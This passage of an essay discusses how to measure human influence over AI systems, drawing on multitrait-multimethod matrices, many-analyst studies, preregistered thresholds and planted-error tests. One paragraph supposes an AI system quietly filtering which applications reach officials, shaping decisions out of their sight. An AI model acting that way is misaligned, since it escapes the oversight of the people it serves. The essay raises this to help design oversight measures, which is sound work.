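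Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that neither AI's capability nor people's control over it has an agreed numerical scale. H in the model above has no such scale either. Nobody can calculate b without a separate measure of influence, so any claim about whether an indicator responds to human influence has to be based on an argument about how that indicator works. This argument is easy to make for signatures, because they can't fall while the law requires them. It is much harder for the share of code that Claude writes, because people's influence could rise or fall as that share grows.

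This uncertainty allows the mistake Merelman saw in research on nondecisions. Someone convinced that people are losing influence could accept every indicator that falls and dismiss every steady one as insensitive, while someone convinced of the opposite could attribute every decline to a change in the indicator's bias. Both would be using a correct point about measurement to protect a conclusion they had already reached.

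Publishing an indicator can also change what it measures. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail makes it fail, and he notes that economists have found similar effects with indices and models. Suppose a government reports that AI systems now make 40 percent of its decisions on welfare benefits, and the legislature responds by requiring caseworkers to decide the difficult cases. If people's influence then holds steady, critics may say the warning was wrong, although the decline may have stopped only because the government published the figure.

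## How can a measure of human influence be made less dependent on its method?

Psychologists who tested personality and ability faced the same problem as community researchers, because a score may reflect the type of test as much as the person. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed separating the two by measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. A trait here is whatever the researcher wants to measure, such as a kind of influence.

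### A matrix for two kinds of influence

Suppose a researcher studies 100 government offices where officials work with an AI system. She wants to know how much influence the officials have over the agenda, meaning which problems the office takes up, and over outcomes, meaning what it decides. She measures both by a staff survey and again from decision records, so each office has four scores. These are the correlations across the 100 offices:

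| | Agenda, survey | Outcomes, survey | Agenda, records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, survey | .65 | | |
| Agenda, records | .30 | .20 | |
| Outcomes, records | .20 | .30 | .50 |

The two measures of influence over the agenda correlate at only .30, while the two survey scores correlate at .65 even though they are supposed to measure different things. The survey may mostly measure whether staff like working in the office.

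The .65 correlation alone doesn't prove this, because officials who set the agenda may also tend to decide the outcomes. But if that were the whole explanation, agenda and outcomes should also correlate highly when the researcher takes one from the survey and the other from the records. That correlation is only .20. Campbell and Fiske treat a gap like the one between .65 and .20 as the sign that the method contributed to the higher correlation.

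A simple model can put a number on it. Suppose each score is the sum of a trait, a method effect and random error, and that the two methods have nothing in common. Let t be the trait's share of the variation in every score, r the true correlation between the two traits, and m the survey method's share:

- Same trait, different methods: t = .30
- Different traits, different methods: t × r = .20
- Different traits, both by survey: t × r + m = .65

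So m is .45, which means the method accounts for 45 percent of the variation in the survey scores. The trait accounts for 30 percent and error for the other 25 percent. For the records, the same calculation gives 30 percent each for trait and method and 40 percent for error. The survey is therefore more consistent than the records, but more of its consistency comes from the method.

Campbell and Fiske found that real tests often did this badly or worse. In one study, students rated their classmates, and the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while the courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association measure of courtesy. In another, peers rated 166 people for intelligence and effort. The intelligence ratings correlated at .46 with both an objective measure of intelligence and an objective measure of effort. The two objective measures correlated at only .10 with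 each other, so the raters had apparently given hard workers credit for being clever. Both studies relied on people's opinions of others, as the reputational method does.

Researchers on power have usually had only one cell of such a matrix. Hoffmann-Lange cites Franz Urban Pappi's study of a medium-sized West German city, where a reputation for power correlated at .43 with a central place in the leaders' communication network. Pappi thought the two measures captured different aspects of influence. He may have been right, but two flawed measures of the same thing could also produce a correlation of .43. Measuring a second trait, such as social prestige, would have helped. If reputation for power had correlated at .80 with reputation for prestige, the informants would probably not have been distinguishing between the two.

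### What the matrix needs, and what it misses

The methods have to be independent, though Campbell and Fiske regarded independence as a matter of degree. If the same officials fill in the survey and write the records, their habits will raise all the correlations between the two methods. If this adds .15 to each, the correlation between the agenda measures would rise from .30 to .45 and look more convincing, but the correlation between different traits would also rise, from .20 to .35. The difference would still be .10, so researchers should pay more attention to it than to the size of either correlation.

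The matrix also needs many cases, and most community power studies covered only one city. With 100 offices, the 95 percent intervals around correlations of .30 and .65 are roughly .11 to .47 and .52 to .75. With 25 offices, they widen to –.11 to .62 and .34 to .83, and the researcher could no longer be confident that the method dominates.

If the measures disagree, the matrix may not show why. Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons: neither method measures the trait well, one of them measures something else, or the trait isn't a single thing. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that the original procedure also mixes measurement error into the correlations and lacks formal tests. Newer statistical models address these faults, but they often fail to produce a usable solution, even with data simulated to fit them. Marsh and colleagues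 propose a compromise that measures each trait with several questions and corrects for error before comparing correlations. They demonstrate it with data from 18,047 students, far more cases than a study of offices or cities is likely to have.

A more basic limit is that the matrix may not reveal a general loss of influence. Correlations across offices depend on how the offices score relative to one another, so if officials everywhere lost 20 points of influence at once, every number in the matrix could stay the same. The matrix can help a researcher choose an indicator, but she then has to follow that indicator's level over time, or correlate changes rather than scores.

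### Combining methods in one study

Later researchers on elites and policy combined the old methods mainly to get a more complete list of the powerful. Hoffmann-Lange cites Edward Laumann and David Knoke's 1987 book on American energy and health policy. They built the core of their list from organizations' participation in decisions, using congressional testimony, newspaper reports and lobbyist registers. They then used reputation to fill the gaps, asking experts which organizations were missing and adding any with at least five nominations. Knoke, Pappi and others used the same approach in the 1990s to compare labor policy in the United States, Germany and Japan.

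John Higley and his colleagues started from formal posts instead. They asked holders of top positions in the United States, Australia and West Germany to name the influential people they had dealt with on the national issue that had occupied them most in the past year. Most of the people named also held top posts, but a few held none, and a positional study would have missed those few. The question also avoids Wolfinger's objection about scope, because respondents report on one issue they know well rather than on influence in general.

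Merging lists from different sources can hide important differences between them. In a 2015 study of Indonesia, researchers compared 815 political figures whose names often appeared together in newspapers with 1,178 holders of top posts. Only 22 percent of the post-holders were on the newspaper list, which had more than twice the proportion of business and military figures. A merged list of about 1,730 names would have hidden how much more important these figures appeared in one source than in the other. Researchers who merge lists should therefore publish the separate ones as well.

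Combining methods also can't reveal what all of them miss. Suppose each of three methods misses 20 percent of the influential people in a city. If the omissions are unrelated, less than 1 percent of those people will be missed by all three. If the methods all miss the same people, 20 percent stay missing however many such methods the researcher adds. The second case is a real danger because most decisional studies, as Hoffmann-Lange notes, have started from a list of post-holders. Someone who quietly keeps an issue off the agenda may hold no post, have no public reputation and appear in no record of a decision.

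An AI system could have this kind of influence if it sorted applications and sent only some of them to officials. It would hold no office and sign nothing, and staff who never saw the other applications would have no reason to mention it. A researcher would have to start elsewhere, for example by taking a random sample of applicants and finding out what happened to each one.

### Same data, different answers

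Researchers who use the same method and data still have to decide how to define each variable, which cases to exclude and which statistical model to use. In a many-analyst study, the organizers give many teams the same dataset and question, then compare their answers.

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned than to light-skinned players. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means dark-skinned players had twice the odds of a red card. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant relationship. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work explained little of the difference between estimates.

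*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment, in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams ran 1,253 statistical models on survey data from 31 countries. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17 percent were significantly positive, and the rest were not clearly different from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data couldn't test it. The organizers recorded over a hundred features of the analyses and the teams, but these left 95 percent of the variation in the estimates unexplained.

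In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams were not really testing one hypothesis. They could combine different measures of immigration with six measures of policy support, and much of the variation was between models from the same team. Most of the estimates were also close to zero, as in the earlier research the experiment built on. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had deliberately imitated a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points apply to "human influence over AI," which is at least as vague as "support for social policies."

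These experiments used questions their organizers had picked, perhaps because they expected disagreement. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many coauthors therefore drew a random sample of 100 published studies, stratified by field, and had at least five analysts recheck one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite. The size of the effect varied more. Only 34 percent of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57 percent were within 0.20. The sample probably makes published research look more robust than it is, because the researchers left out studies whose data they couldn't get or whose results they couldn't reproduce.

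Reported trends in human influence could easily vary this much. One team of analysts might find that influence fell by four points when another would find no change in the same records, and nobody would discover the difference unless a second team analyzed them.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a loss

Before seeing any data, someone who wants to track human influence over AI can write down which results would count as a loss of influence. That makes it harder for either side to explain away a result it doesn't like.

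Any threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed losses. Suppose an indicator's random error has a standard deviation of three points, and a government will declare a loss if the reading falls at least five points below its starting level. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 5 percent in any one year but 39 percent over ten years. Raising the threshold to eight points cuts the ten-year figure to about 4 percent, but a real fall of five points would then trigger the alarm only 16 percent of the time in a given year.

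A threshold is also not enough by itself. Breznau's teams all had to submit their plans before running their models, and their results still diverged, because a plan commits only the team that wrote it. Prescribing a common design may not help much either. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025), 146 teams estimated the effect of a policy, first with few constraints and then with a shared research design. The middle half of the estimates covered 3.1 percentage points in the first round and 4.0 in the second. The plan for an indicator of influence should therefore also specify how to clean the data, down to the computer code. But a plan this detailed is rigid. If it is written for today's systems, it may count the wrong things in five years, and an organization that knows the threshold can try to stay just above it.

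### Testing the indicator where the answer is known

Researchers can set up offices where they know roughly how much influence the officials have, even without an agreed scale of human influence. In the invented example below, officials in the first office make each decision before they see the AI system's recommendation. The second office works the same way but has a more accurate system. In the third, a manager has told the officials to approve whatever the system recommends. The researchers also plant some clearly wrong recommendations.

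| Indicator | Officials decide | Officials decide, better system | Officials must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions signed by a person | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Decisions that differ from the recommendation | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| Planted errors that officials correct | 85% | 85% | 0% |

Signatures fail the test because they are the same everywhere. The share of decisions that differ from the recommendation also fails, because it drops from 12 to 2 percent when the system improves, even though the officials have lost no influence. Comparing only the first and last offices would miss this problem. Campbell and Fiske similarly required that a psychological test not correlate with traits it is meant to be distinct from. Only the planted errors separate influence from the quality of the system. They would also help show whether officials in the permit office, who rejected just ten recommendations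 a year, were reading the files, since officials who were would catch most of the errors.

Someone has to stop planted errors before they harm real applicants, and officials who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual. Small tests are also imprecise. If officials correct 16 of 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. Obvious errors test only whether officials can veto bad decisions, not whether they influence which applications reach them. An indicator that can distinguish full control from none may still miss a slow decline from 80 percent to 60.

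### Publishing every indicator

An organization that measures human influence with ten indicators may well find one that shows the result it wants. Suppose human influence hasn't changed, and each indicator has a 5 percent chance of showing a significant fall by chance and a 5 percent chance of showing a significant rise. If the errors are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one indicator falls significantly, and the same chance that at least one rises. Someone who sees only the chosen figure can't tell how many others the organization measured.

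Publishing all ten, with their definitions and any cut-offs, removes this advantage. Aczel and colleagues show how much the cut-off can matter. They counted a claim as robust if every analyst reached the original conclusion, and 34 percent of claims qualified. They also reported that the figure would be 39 percent if more than four-fifths of the analysts had to agree, and 80 percent if a majority was enough. Reporting only one of these figures could have made social science look either fragile or sound. Anthropic's figures for the research that Claude leads or does alone are similarly sensitive to the cut-off.

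The drawback is that readers can now choose which of the ten figures to quote. A critic can pick the worst and a company's press office the best. Naming one main indicator in advance helps, but it brings back the risk of choosing a poor one. Companies may also have good reasons to keep some records, such as customer data, private.

Organizations can apply the same principle to the analysis. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* describes a cheaper substitute for recruiting dozens of teams, called a multiverse analysis. One team runs every defensible version of the analysis and reports the whole range of results. Five choices with three options each produce 243 versions, which a computer can run quickly. But the team can only include options it has thought of and must decide which ones are defensible.

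### Who should do the measuring?

Companies like Anthropic have a stake in their own figures, so outsiders should do the measuring. But outsiders may hesitate to publish bad news if the company pays for the work or can withdraw access to its records.

Outsiders may also have views of their own. Borjas and Breznau used data from the immigration experiment in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, a later version of which was published in 2026 as *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. They reported that pro-immigration teams estimated more positive effects of immigration on support for social programs, and anti-immigration teams more negative ones. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the numbers but traced the association to a coding error, which had in effect excluded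 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it. The evidence for ideological bias in that experiment is therefore weak. But teams with no stake in the answer still disagreed widely, so replacing a company's own analysts with a single outside team would remove the conflict of interest but leave the result almost as dependent on who did the analysis.

Two or three outside teams would be better, provided their methods differ. If they all use the same AI model to rate the same transcripts, their agreement shows only that the model is consistent. Using several teams also takes longer. The red-card project took 20 months from building the dataset to revising the paper, and an office could replace its AI system more than once in that time. As a compromise, one outside team could publish a quick reading each quarter while others recheck a sample of its results more slowly.
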